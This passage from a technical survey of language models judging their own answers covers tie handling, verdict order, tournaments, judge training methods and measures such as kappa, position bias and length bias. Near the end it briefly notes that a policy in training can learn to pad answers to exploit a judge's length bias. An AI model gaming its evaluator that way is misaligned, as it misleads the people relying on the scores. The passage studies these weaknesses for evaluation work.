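A developer can instead ask for A or B and work out ties afterwards, for example by treating any average between 0.45 and 0.55 as a tie. X's 0.625 would then count as a win. The developer can choose the band's width by testing it on labelled pairs. In evaluation, a tie can count as half a win for each answer. DPO needs a winner and a loser, so the simplest approach there is to drop tied pairs. But the remaining pairs are easier, so accuracy on them overstates the judge's ability.

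Breaking ties by a fixed rule can introduce a bias. When Lee and colleagues prepared training comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, they counted the longer answer as better whenever the ratings tied. A judge trained on these labels learns to prefer the longer answer in close cases.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

Language models write from left to right, so reasons that come after the verdict letter cannot affect it. Lee and colleagues put the verdict first for speed, this method's main advantage. During training, the judge can stop after one token. A developer who wants to inspect a verdict can let the judge continue, but the explanation will support the letter already written, even if it is wrong.

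A judge that gives its reasons first may reach a different verdict. In the table, writing an explanation first made all three small judges more accurate at comparing answers, by 4.8 to 20.9 points with averaged probabilities. GPT-4o lost 1.9 points on RewardBench but gained 1.4 on MT-Bench, so the evidence for stronger judges is mixed. When marking answers separately, every judge in the table did better without an explanation.

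*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* attributes the losses to the explanation, which concentrates the probabilities on one verdict. Once the judge has written that daily watering would drown the basil, it will almost certainly choose the answer that advises against daily watering. In GPT-4o's comparisons on RewardBench, writing an explanation first reduced the average standard deviation of the verdict from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities then reflect one line of reasoning and no longer show how uncertain the judge was before writing it.

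This also makes order swapping less informative. If the model's explanation argues for whichever answer comes first, X might get 0.99 in one order and 0.02 in the other. The average is 0.505, nearly a tie, and neither number shows which preference was weaker. Sampling several explanations in each order can recover some of that information, but it takes more compute.

These results come from models prompted for a short explanation, with one prompt design per format. Judges trained to reason at length now commonly write their reasons first. Su and colleagues trained such judges to imitate specialist judges, called teachers. When the teachers' prompts included written criteria for mathematics, code or safety, the resulting judge's average output grew from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens and its accuracy rose by 1.70 points. The criteria may have improved the reasoning as well as lengthened it, so the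 gain doesn't show that longer explanations are better in themselves.

Asking for reasons before the verdict makes most sense when finding the better answer takes some work, such as checking a proof or a program. This fits the earlier finding that a model judged more accurately after it was trained to solve the problem before giving its verdict. If the judge has to label hundreds of thousands of simple pairs, asking for a single-token verdict with the answers in each order takes far less computation, and the savings can go towards more comparisons.

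### Comparing answers or marking them separately

Marking each answer separately avoids position bias. In the table, GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared answers, while all three small judges were more accurate when they marked each answer separately without giving an explanation. The researchers suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of the second answer. They didn't train any of the judges for this experiment, so the result doesn't rule out that a small self-judge could compare answers well if it were trained to.

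Using only the most probable mark from 1 to 9 produced ties on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the average mark, weighted by probability, picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time. Extending the scale to 99 did not solve the problem for the most probable mark, partly because the judges gave round numbers more probability. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 3.6%, against 0.2% for a neighbouring number.

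A compromise is to show the judge both answers and ask it to score each one. When it gave no explanations, Llama-3.1-8B was 76.8% accurate on RewardBench with this method, compared with 68.6% when it had to choose A or B.

Comparisons appear to be more repeatable than marks when two answers are similar in quality. Yagubyan also asked the judges to mark each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. About 45% of the variation in marks came from the same judge marking the same answer differently, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.60. The average gap between the two answers' mean marks was only 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the noise is normally distributed and independent, one mark for each answer would put the two answers in the right order about 59% of the time with a gap of 0.19, and about 66% of the time with a gap of 0.36. A single comparison reproduced the judge's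 usual verdict 86.6% of the time.

Yagubyan suggests that forced comparisons can create winners where there is no real difference in quality. That is possible, but the answers' average marks were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. The judges may have detected differences that the scale could not capture. Without human labels for these pairs, the study cannot show which explanation is right or whether the more repeatable format is more accurate.

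Turning comparisons into scores is difficult too. Lee and colleagues tried comparing every answer with the same blank reply and using its probability of winning as its score, but the score was always close to 1 because almost any answer beats a blank. They therefore compared each answer with the preferred answer from the dataset in the unsuccessful reinforcement learning experiment described earlier.

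### Choosing among many answers

A policy can write several answers to a request and let a judge pick the best, either to show to the user or to use as the winner in a training pair. Developers call this best-of-N sampling. With 16 answers, comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, while a knockout tournament takes 15. In the tournament, the judge compares the answers in pairs and the winners advance, leaving one after four rounds.

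| Method for 16 answers | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout tournament | 15 | 30 |
| Full round | 120 | 240 |

The difference matters most when the judge writes reasons. At 4,395 tokens per judgement, a tournament that judges each pair in both orders would generate about 132,000 tokens for one request. A full round, which compares every answer with every other, would generate more than a million.

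The tournament's weakness is that one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. If the best answer wins each match with probability 0.84, and the matches are independent, its chance of winning all four rounds is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. At 0.68 per match, the chance falls to 21%, which is still better than the 6% chance of finding the best answer with a random pick. Even when the best answer loses, the winner can still be good, because it has to beat four opponents.

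More votes per match can help. With three independent votes, a 68% chance of winning a match becomes 76%, and the chance of surviving four rounds rises from 21% to 33%. The tournament then takes 45 judgements instead of 15. But repeated verdicts on a pair are rarely independent. If the best answer is short and the judge prefers long ones, it may lose every vote.

In a full round, one loss matters less because it doesn't eliminate an answer. Suppose the best answer again wins 68% of its matches and the other 15 are equally good. The best answer then wins 10.2 matches on average, against 7.3 for each of the others, though another answer can still finish ahead of it by chance.

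Cyclic verdicts (A over B, B over C and C over A) are a problem for both methods because no ranking fits all three. In a three-answer knockout, the answer that sits out the first match wins. If A and B meet first, A wins that match and then loses to C, but if B and C meet first, A is the final winner. A full round gives each answer one win, so all three tie.

Cycles appear to be rare when the judge's probabilities are averaged over both orders. On MT-Bench, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found inconsistent verdicts in 0.3% to 0.7% of groups of three answers for GPT-4o, and in 2.3% to 4.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The higher figure in each range is for judges that explained their reasoning before choosing. A judge that tossed a fair coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of groups.

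With letters instead of probabilities, the rates were 2.2% to 2.6% for GPT-4o and 21.8% to 23.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures overstate the number of cycles because the measure also counts some inconsistencies that involve ties, such as A beating B, B tying with C, and A tying with C. Ties are common with a weak judge because its verdicts often differ between the two orders, and the rule for letters treats every such disagreement as a tie. The answers in this test came from different models. Sixteen answers from one policy are likely to be closer in quality, so cycles may be more common among them.

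A judge can also rank all the answers in one prompt. In the same study, GPT-4o ranked six MT-Bench answers directly and put 86.8% of pairs in the right order, about as many as when it compared the answers two at a time. Direct ranking takes one judgement instead of 15 comparisons, but the answers' positions in the list influenced the ranking more than when the judge compared each pair before ranking them.

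SELF-JUDGE uses a knockout tournament to choose among 16 of the model's own answers. Lee and colleagues tested this with two versions of their 7-billion-parameter model after self-training. One had learned to judge from overall preferences, and the other had also learned from separate principles and written rationales. GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests.

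| Version | Wins with one answer | Wins after choosing from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 80.75% | 84.47% |
| Judge trained with principles and rationales | 79.98% | 88.39% |

The second version's gain of 8.41 points is far larger than sampling error would explain. The plain version's gain of 3.72 points is less certain, at about two standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The second version may also have used more information for each match, because Lee and colleagues let it combine verdicts across principles. With four principles and both orders, a tournament takes 120 judgements instead of 30, and the extra judgements could explain some of the second version's advantage.

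Length probably doesn't explain the difference between the two versions, although GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher. As the number of candidates grew, the second version's chosen answers lengthened more steadily than the plain version's and contained less repetition. A bigger problem is that both judges were trained on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 also evaluated the results. The gains therefore show that the judges could pick answers GPT-4 would rate highly, but people might rate those answers lower. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, scores rose by only 0.08 for the plain version and 0.02 for the second, although Lee and colleagues didn't run the tournament on questions that require the model to write its most probable answer.

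## Training a model to judge as well as answer

The same preference data can teach a model to answer and to judge. Lee and colleagues turn every preference record into one example of answering and two of judging. The record for the basil question becomes:

| Prompt | Target |
|---|---|
| The question about the wilting basil | The answer about checking the soil |
| The judgement template, with the soil answer as A and the daily-watering answer as B | A |
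| The same template with the answers swapped | B |

The full training set is the union of the two kinds of example:

$$D^{+} = \{(x, y_w)\} \cup \{(C(x, y_w, y_l),\, J)\}$$

Here *x* is the request, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the better and worse answers, *C* is the filled template and *J* is the letter of the better answer. Lee and colleagues call SFT on this union judge-augmented supervised fine-tuning. The loss for each example is

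$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(\text{target}_t \mid \text{prompt}, \text{target}_{<t})$$

The sum covers only the target's tokens. A filled template contains the worse answer, so counting the prompt's tokens too would train the model to give bad advice, such as watering basil every day.

Using both orders stops the model from learning to favour one position. If the better answer always came first, the model could bring its loss close to zero by writing A every time. With both orders in the data, a model that gives A a probability of 0.9 whatever the answers contain has losses of 0.11 and 2.30 on the two judging examples, an average of 1.20. This is higher than the average loss of 0.69 for a model that has no preference and gives each letter 0.5.

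In Lee and colleagues' templates, the target is a short fixed sentence that ends with the letter of the better answer. The model soon learns to predict the fixed words, so most of the remaining loss comes from the letter. They trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B in a single pass over the data.

### Adding principles and written reasons

A single letter is a small training target, so Lee and colleagues also tested whether richer judging examples would help. They used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated answers to about 64,000 prompts for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and gave a reason for each rating. The plain judge learned from the average ratings. A second judge learned from separate comparisons on each principle, with the principle named in the template. For a third judge, the target also included GPT-4's reasons.

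| Training | Agreement with GPT-4's ratings | Wins for its own answers on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.9% | n/a |
| Judge, average ratings | 80.5% | 67.4% |
| Judge, named principles | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| Judge, named principles and written reasons | 84.0% | 65.7% |

The team held out about 6,400 prompts, a tenth of the total, for testing. With one pair per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two judges would be about 0.7 points. The plain judge's lead over the reward model is therefore within the error, but the 2.4-point gain from written reasons is not.

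The third judge writes its verdict before its reasons, so its higher accuracy cannot come from reasoning during judging and must come from how training changed its weights. One plausible explanation is that a model has to notice an answer's faults to predict GPT-4's criticism of it, and that noticing them also helps it predict the verdict letter.

The judges' own answers followed a different pattern. The plain judge was trained on 57,266 comparisons and 57,569 answers, about one comparison per answer. Using separate principles raised the number of comparisons to 202,887, and the model's win rate fell by 8.1 points. Lee and colleagues think that so many judging examples biased the model towards judging. Adding written reasons recovered all but 1.7 points of the loss, and that gap is too small to distinguish from chance with 805 requests. They suggest that the reasons helped because they made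 the targets look more like ordinary answers. It's also possible that the model learned to write more like GPT-4, which wrote the reasons and picked the winners on AlpacaEval.

### Filtering a model's own evaluations

A model needs examples to learn to give reasons for its judgements, and records of people's choices rarely include reasons. Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write its own examples. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 of the top-ranked answers in Open Assistant, a dataset with several human-written answers to each request, ranked by people. They then had it write a short justification and a mark out of five for each answer in a separate set, and used the human rankings to decide which of these examples to keep.

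The team kept the evaluations only if the marks put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. Suppose people ranked the soil answer first, a vague tip about sunlight second and daily watering third. The evaluations would be kept if the marks were 5, 3 and 1, but not if they were 3, 5 and 1. The team also discarded some evaluations with the most common mark, which left 1,630 for training and 541 for testing. Training on the 1,630 evaluations produced the large rise in accuracy described earlier.

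This filter checks only the order of the marks, so a justification that praises the soil answer for the wrong reason can still pass. The filter also removes the cases where the model disagrees with people, which may be the cases it could learn most from.

These recipes use human judgement at different stages. In Yuan and colleagues' recipe, people wrote the answers for the first round of SFT and ranked the answers used by the filter. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on HH-Helpful, people chose the better answer in each pair. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied both the ratings and the reasons, so the 84.0% measures agreement with GPT-4, not people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs either human preference data or a strong model to produce the labels.

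### Learning from wrong judgements

Later methods also use the judgements that a filter would throw away. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, trained a judge called Con-J on contrasts between its own right and wrong judgements. For each pair of answers, Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote eight judgements, each with a rationale followed by a verdict. The team checked the verdicts against the known label and matched right judgements with wrong ones, making up to four pairs. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the right judgement in each pair. A small SFT loss on the right judgements helped prevent overoptimisation.

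Sometimes all eight judgements favour the same answer, so there is no opposing judgement to contrast with them. Ye and colleagues therefore also prompted the model with hints about which answer was better, one correct and one incorrect, to get a judgement for each side. This works for any pair, but the model is writing reasons for a conclusion it was given. If a hint leads it to defend daily watering, its rationale may be less natural than one from a real mistake.

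Ye and colleagues found that SFT on correct judgements alone was not enough. They suggest this is because correct judgements for different prompts can share nearly all their words. For one prompt, the correct judgement might be that answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better, and for another it might be the reverse. SFT may teach the model the shared wording without teaching it which answer has the errors. DPO trains on the difference between a correct and an incorrect judgement of the same pair of answers, so wording common to both counts for less.

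They also argue that learning to predict rationales makes a judge less likely to learn shortcuts from the data, such as choosing the longer answer. A bias towards length doesn't help a model predict a remark about a calculation error. But rationales can contain the same bias, for example by praising a long answer for its detail, so the argument depends on the quality of the rationales.

Human annotators labelled the roughly 220,000 comparisons in Con-J's main datasets, which cover creative writing, mathematics and code. A second annotator checked each label. Ye and colleagues report that Con-J was more accurate than GPT-4o and than a reward model trained on the same data. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), an earlier version of the work, described Con-J and the reward model only as comparable. Yu and colleagues list a RewardBench score of 87.1% for a public version of Con-J trained on 80,000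 comparisons.

Yu and colleagues trained a judge in two stages, SFT and then DPO, and divided the data between them by difficulty. GPT-4o first judged each pair in both orders, with step-by-step reasons. If it chose the labelled answer both times, they used its judgement as a target for SFT. The remaining pairs went to the second stage, where the newly trained judge wrote six judgements of each. They sorted these into right and wrong by comparing them with the label, then used DPO to train the judge to prefer the right ones. Each stage used about 20,000 examples.

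The labels came from public datasets, including several preference collections and one dataset that records whether mathematical solutions are correct. One of the preference collections was UltraFeedback, so some labels again came from GPT-4. The team also balanced the data so that the better answer was equally likely to be the shorter or the longer one.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | RewardBench |
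|---|---|
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 87.0% |
| Base model with the SFT stage only | 87.7% |
| Instruction-tuned version with the DPO stage only | 91.8% |
| Base model with both stages | 92.7% |

Most of the improvement came from DPO. Starting DPO from the SFT model instead of Qwen's instruction-tuned version added 0.9 points, little more than one standard error.

### Rewarding the right verdict

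Reinforcement learning needs only a label for each pair, not a pre-written judgement to imitate or a rejected one for contrast. The judge reasons at length and then gives a verdict, and a program awards 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several judgements of the same pair and compares each reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 judgements are right, the average is 0.25. The right ones score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that pair.

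RM-R1 and RRM, two families of judges from 2025, learned this way from existing preference labels. The method's weakness is that every token in a judgement gets the same credit. A random guess has a 50% chance of earning the full reward, and careful reasoning that ends with the wrong letter earns nothing.

Sun and colleagues address part of this problem in S2J, the method described earlier in which the judge writes its own solution before comparing the two answers. A correct verdict earns half a point and a good solution earns the other half. For questions with known answers, a program checks the solution. For open requests, a separate reward model scores the solution and the two answers, and the judge earns the second half point if its solution scores above the midpoint between the two answers. If the reward model ranks the two answers the wrong way round, only the verdict counts.

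S2J needs a reward model during training, at least for open requests. Sun and colleagues describe the method as self-evolving because it doesn't imitate a stronger model's judgements. But a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote some of the answers that the 7-billion-parameter judge learned to compare. Human annotators supplied the preference labels for open requests, and the team kept only the labels on which several annotators agreed.

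After training on mathematics alone, the judge's agreement with people's preferences fell from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding general questions with known answers brought it back to 59.8%, and adding the human-labelled comparisons raised it to 64.3%. Accuracy on questions with known answers also rose slightly, so in this experiment learning people's preferences didn't make the judge worse at spotting mistakes.

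Sun and colleagues tested several 7-billion-parameter judges on the same benchmarks. In the table, PPE Correctness consists of answers that a program can check, and PPE Preference consists of people's votes between chatbots.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 79.1% | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Yu and colleagues' two-stage judge | 88.2% | 59.1% | 59.8% |
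| RM-R1, trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.2% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| S2J, trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.0% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.1% | 61.0% | 59.8% |
| RRM, trained from the DeepSeek model | 82.2% | 64.6% | 58.8% |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. The two-stage judge scored 9.1 points above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RewardBench, but only 2.4 points above on PPE Correctness and slightly below on PPE Preference. S2J improved on all three tests and used 20,000 comparisons, while RM-R1 used 72,700 and RRM used 112,000.

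### Combining specialist judges

A judge trained on several subjects at once can get worse at one as it improves at another. Su and colleagues found that adding safety comparisons to a mixture of mathematics and code lowered a judge's accuracy on mathematics by 2.96 points. Their method, RM-OPD (October 2026), trains a separate judge for each subject, using GRPO and labelled verdicts, then transfers the skills of all three judges to one model. It uses 74,000 labelled comparisons in total.

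In the transfer stage, the final model (the student) writes its own judgements, and the specialist judge for the subject (the teacher) gives a probability for every token the student wrote. The training signal for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's, with extreme values cut off. Suppose the student, checking a sum, writes that the result is "correct", a word to which it gave a probability of 0.50. If the teacher gives that word 0.05, the signal is −2.30, and training makes the word less likely at that point. If the student had written "wrong" with a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gave it 0.60, the signal would be +1.10. The student therefore gets feedback on each step of its reasoning as well as on the verdict.

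Judgements of mathematics are long and made up 63% of the student's tokens, compared with 15% for safety. Su and colleagues reweighted the subjects so that mathematics would not dominate. Without this step, accuracy fell by 3.43 points on code and 2.48 on safety, but hardly changed on mathematics.

The table compares RM-OPD with ordinary reinforcement learning on the mixed data, both starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The figures are averages over each benchmark's subjects, so the RewardBench column isn't comparable with the earlier tables.

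| Training | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 77.2% | 54.8% | 57.9% |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 70.1% | 89.1% | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| RM-OPD | 71.6% | 91.5% | 69.1% | 69.3% |

The largest gain is on JudgeBench, but judging by the percentages, this part of the test probably had only about 90 mathematics pairs and 73 code pairs. If so, the 11.5-point lead over mixed training is about two standard errors. RM-OPD also beat mixed training on all four benchmarks, by 2.1 to 6.1 points, when the starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

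Su and colleagues report that the student can outperform its teachers. With the DeepSeek model, the student averaged 79.5% over twelve test sets, compared with 79.1% for the teachers in their own subjects. It did better on safety and slightly worse on mathematics and code. Outside these subjects, RM-OPD was more accurate than mixed training at judging chat, but less accurate on one of two creative-writing tests (65.0% compared with 67.7%).

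### Does the judge still answer well?

Most of these methods aim only to produce a better judge, but a model that judges its own answers also has to write them. Yu and colleagues included ordinary conversations in their training data to stop the model from forgetting how to answer. Their judge did slightly better than Qwen's instruction-tuned model on general tests, mainly because it scored 3.0 and 1.1 points higher on two Chinese-language exams. It was slightly behind on MMLU, a broad knowledge test in English, and on school mathematics. In conversation, it scored higher than Qwen's model on MT-Bench (8.89 to 8.82) and lower on the Chinese benchmark AlignBench (7.31 to 7.41).

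Reinforcement learning on verdicts also appears to leave a model's problem-solving ability largely intact. In Sun and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 69.6% of problems, while the RM-R1 and RRM judges trained from it solved 70.2% and 69.3%. These differences are within the sampling error, and so is the difference between the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge and its starting model. But the problems all had known answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well the judges would answer open-ended questions, such as one about a wilting plant.

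There is less evidence for the other methods. Ye and colleagues' main claims about Con-J concern its verdicts, rationales and resistance to bias, and Su and colleagues' main experiments test RM-OPD only as a judge. Sun and colleagues report how many problems twelve other models solved but give no such figure for S2J. They report that S2J misjudged fewer of the problems it had solved, but this could also happen if the model could no longer solve the harder problems.

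## Testing the judge against people and known answers

Before training a policy on a judge's verdicts, a developer needs to know how often those verdicts are right. The developer can compare them with people's preferences between the same answers, or have a program check which answer reaches a known result.

### The measures

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label. It is easy to read too much into, because a judge that tosses a coin already matches about half the labels. Kappa corrects for this:

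$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often A and B each win in the judge's verdicts and in the labels. If A wins half the time in both, $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A judge can agree with the correct labels 80% of the time and still do no better than chance. Suppose the better answer comes first in 90 of 100 pairs, and the judge also picks the first answer 90 times. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11.

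Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it receives an identical prompt. The reversal rate is the share of pairs on which it picks a different answer when their order is swapped. Position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first is from 50%. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 80 pairs, whichever comes first in 15, and whichever comes second in 5. The reversal rate is 20%. The answer shown first wins 110 of the 200 verdicts, or 55%, so the position bias is 5 percentage points.

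To test for length bias, researchers often correlate the difference in the answers' lengths with the verdict. A positive correlation does not prove bias, because the longer answer may be better. A stricter test is to add harmless filler to one answer and check whether the verdict changes.

### Taste and correctness

How closely a judge can match people's preferences depends on how often people agree with one another. Yagubyan cites earlier findings that people agreed on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons and 66% of comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers.

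A judge can still agree with a person more often than a second person would. Suppose each person makes the more popular choice with probability *p* on every pair. Two people then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.81 when *p* is 0.89. A judge that always made the popular choice would match 89% of individual labels. But if two people agree 81% of the time because people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same judge would match only 81%. Leaving ties aside, the highest agreement a judge could reach with individual labels is therefore between 81% and 89% on MT-Bench, and between 66% and 78% on Chatbot Arena.

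Questions with known answers have no such ceiling, apart from mistakes in the answer key, so a judge that scores 85% on them is wrong on the other 15%.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges against both kinds of label. They used 21 general-purpose models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. The test data were 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with experts' preferences, 350 pairs from JudgeBench with labels for correctness, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. Every judge used the same template at a temperature of zero. The team suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models might judge differently with it switched on.

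The table gives raw agreement, with kappa in brackets, for six of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (0.511) | 96.4% (0.841) | 95.6% (0.898) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (0.489) | 95.6% (0.875) | 94.3% (0.879) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (0.465) | 66.4% (0.283) | 89.2% (0.769) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% (0.457) | 81.2% (0.606) | 94.0% (0.879) |
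| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% (0.437) | 80.4% (0.578) | 91.9% (0.817) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% (0.406) | 64.5% (0.289) | 82.9% (0.616) |

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by only 0.7 points on MT-Bench, well within the sampling error, but by 29 points on JudgeBench, about ten times the standard error. Testing Llama only against people's preferences would not have shown that it picks the wrong answer in a third of the pairs where one answer is correct.

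MT-Bench also fails to show progress between generations of models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 83.2%, 83.0% and 83.6% of its comparisons, while their accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 66.7% to 75.1% and then 81.2%. All 21 judges scored between 78.8% and 85.1% on MT-Bench. People disagree with each other on some comparisons, which limits how high any judge can score. The best judges may already be close to that limit, in which case a much better judge would hardly score higher.

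Scores on MT-Bench are so close together that small differences move a judge many places in the ranking. Fifth and 18th place are only 6 points of kappa apart. Norman and colleagues give the largest shift between benchmarks as 14 places in their abstract, but 15 in their results and appendix, where Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. They also write that Claude Opus 4.6 stays in the top three on every benchmark, but their appendix ranks it fourth on RewardBench. Neither error matters much, and the accuracies are more informative than the ranks.

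### The gap between agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability on MT-Bench by 34 to 41 points, the difference between its agreement and its kappa. They attribute the gap to chance, but their figures do not fit that explanation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

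$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.849 - 0.511}{1 - 0.511} = 0.69$$

The paper puts chance agreement at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie). At that level, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77.

Ties are the most likely cause. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, lets a judge declare a tie. Norman and colleagues leave out the pairs that people labelled as ties when they calculate raw agreement, but their definition of kappa does not exclude them. On a benchmark where a fifth of the labels are ties, a judge that matches 85% of the untied labels and never calls a tie would agree with 68% of all labels. Chance agreement would be 40% and kappa would be 0.47, in the upper half of the range that Norman and colleagues report. The drop from 85% would come mostly from the judge's failure to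 recognise ties.

The appendix contains another sign that agreement and kappa were calculated from different verdicts. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the higher agreement (96.4% against 95.6%) but Claude Opus 4.6 has the higher kappa. If each judge's two figures came from the same verdicts, chance agreement would be 0.77 for Gemini and 0.65 for Claude. But both judges match nearly all of the same labels, so they must choose A at about the same rate, and their chance agreement should be nearly identical.

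The paper also explains the large gap on MT-Bench by claiming that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it. If two raters each use three labels equally often, they agree by chance a third of the time, and they would agree more often if most labels were the same. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so the gap between agreement and kappa equals the error rate. GPT-5.4's results on RewardBench fit this almost exactly, with 94.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.879.

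Kappa is still useful because it protects against lopsided labels. The standard program for running generative judges on RewardBench, for example, always puts the better answer first, so a judge that always wrote A would score 100%. Every judge's kappa is zero under that arrangement, which is why Norman and colleagues shuffled the order. But a gap of 38 points on MT-Bench is not evidence that 38 points of a judge's agreement were luck. For a self-judge that has to choose A or B, agreement on untied pairs is more relevant, and the developer should calculate kappa on those same pairs.

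### Repeatable verdicts can still depend on position

Norman and colleagues gave 17 of the judges the same pairs three to five times, in both orders. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two sets of verdicts.

| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Reversals, MT-Bench | Reversals, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
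| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, almost always giving the same verdict when shown the same prompt again. But it also reversed most often on MT-Bench, changing its verdict on almost a fifth of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Minimax M2.7 reversed about as often, but its verdicts also changed when the prompt stayed the same, so some of its reversals are just noise. Repeating the question and taking a majority vote could help Minimax but would do almost nothing for Qwen.

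If a judge always picks a winner and its pick changes when the two answers swap places, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it averages 50% on such pairs. Qwen scored 64.5% on JudgeBench and changed its pick on 36.7% of pairs. It was therefore right on roughly 73% of the remaining pairs, so position explains only part of its poor result.

The paper's figures for position bias run from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The larger values need some caution. If a judge always picks a winner, its position bias can be at most half its reversal rate, because each position wins once when swapping the answers doesn't change the verdict. Qwen's reversal rate would therefore limit its bias to 0.095. Norman and colleagues may have counted ties as losses for the first answer, or used a different scale from the one they define. Their reversal rates are safer to rely on and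 support the same conclusion about Qwen.

Yagubyan's small study also found signs of position bias. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored the answer listed first on 21 of 29 pairs, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's favored the first answer on 17, which is well within the range expected by chance. But GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in each pair, so a preference for its own style could explain part of its result.

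Repeatability varies greatly between pairs. Of Yagubyan's 29 pairs, 14 were stable, and on average 2.9% of their verdicts went against the majority. On the other 15, the average was 23.6%. Those pairs needed 15 votes to match the 50-vote majority nine times out of ten, and on the hardest of them even 50 votes were too few for 95%. The two judges were also unstable on different subjects. On coding, 39% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 22% of GPT-4.1-mini's went against the majority, compared with 11% and 32% on reasoning. A judge can be close to guessing on one subject without its overall average showing it, though with about three pairs per subject, the differences here could be chance.

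### Does length still matter?

In 2023, researchers regularly found that judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.02, so none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. Norman and colleagues caution that they tested only one template.

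*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used the stricter test, adding a fixed piece of innocuous text to an answer. It measured a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for judges in the newer MiniMax M2 family. These numbers can't be compared directly with the correlations, which are on a different scale, but they show that judges can react to padding even if length and verdicts are unrelated across a whole benchmark. A policy in training can learn to pad its answers, so the padding test is closer to the danger of self-judging.

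### Replacing the judge

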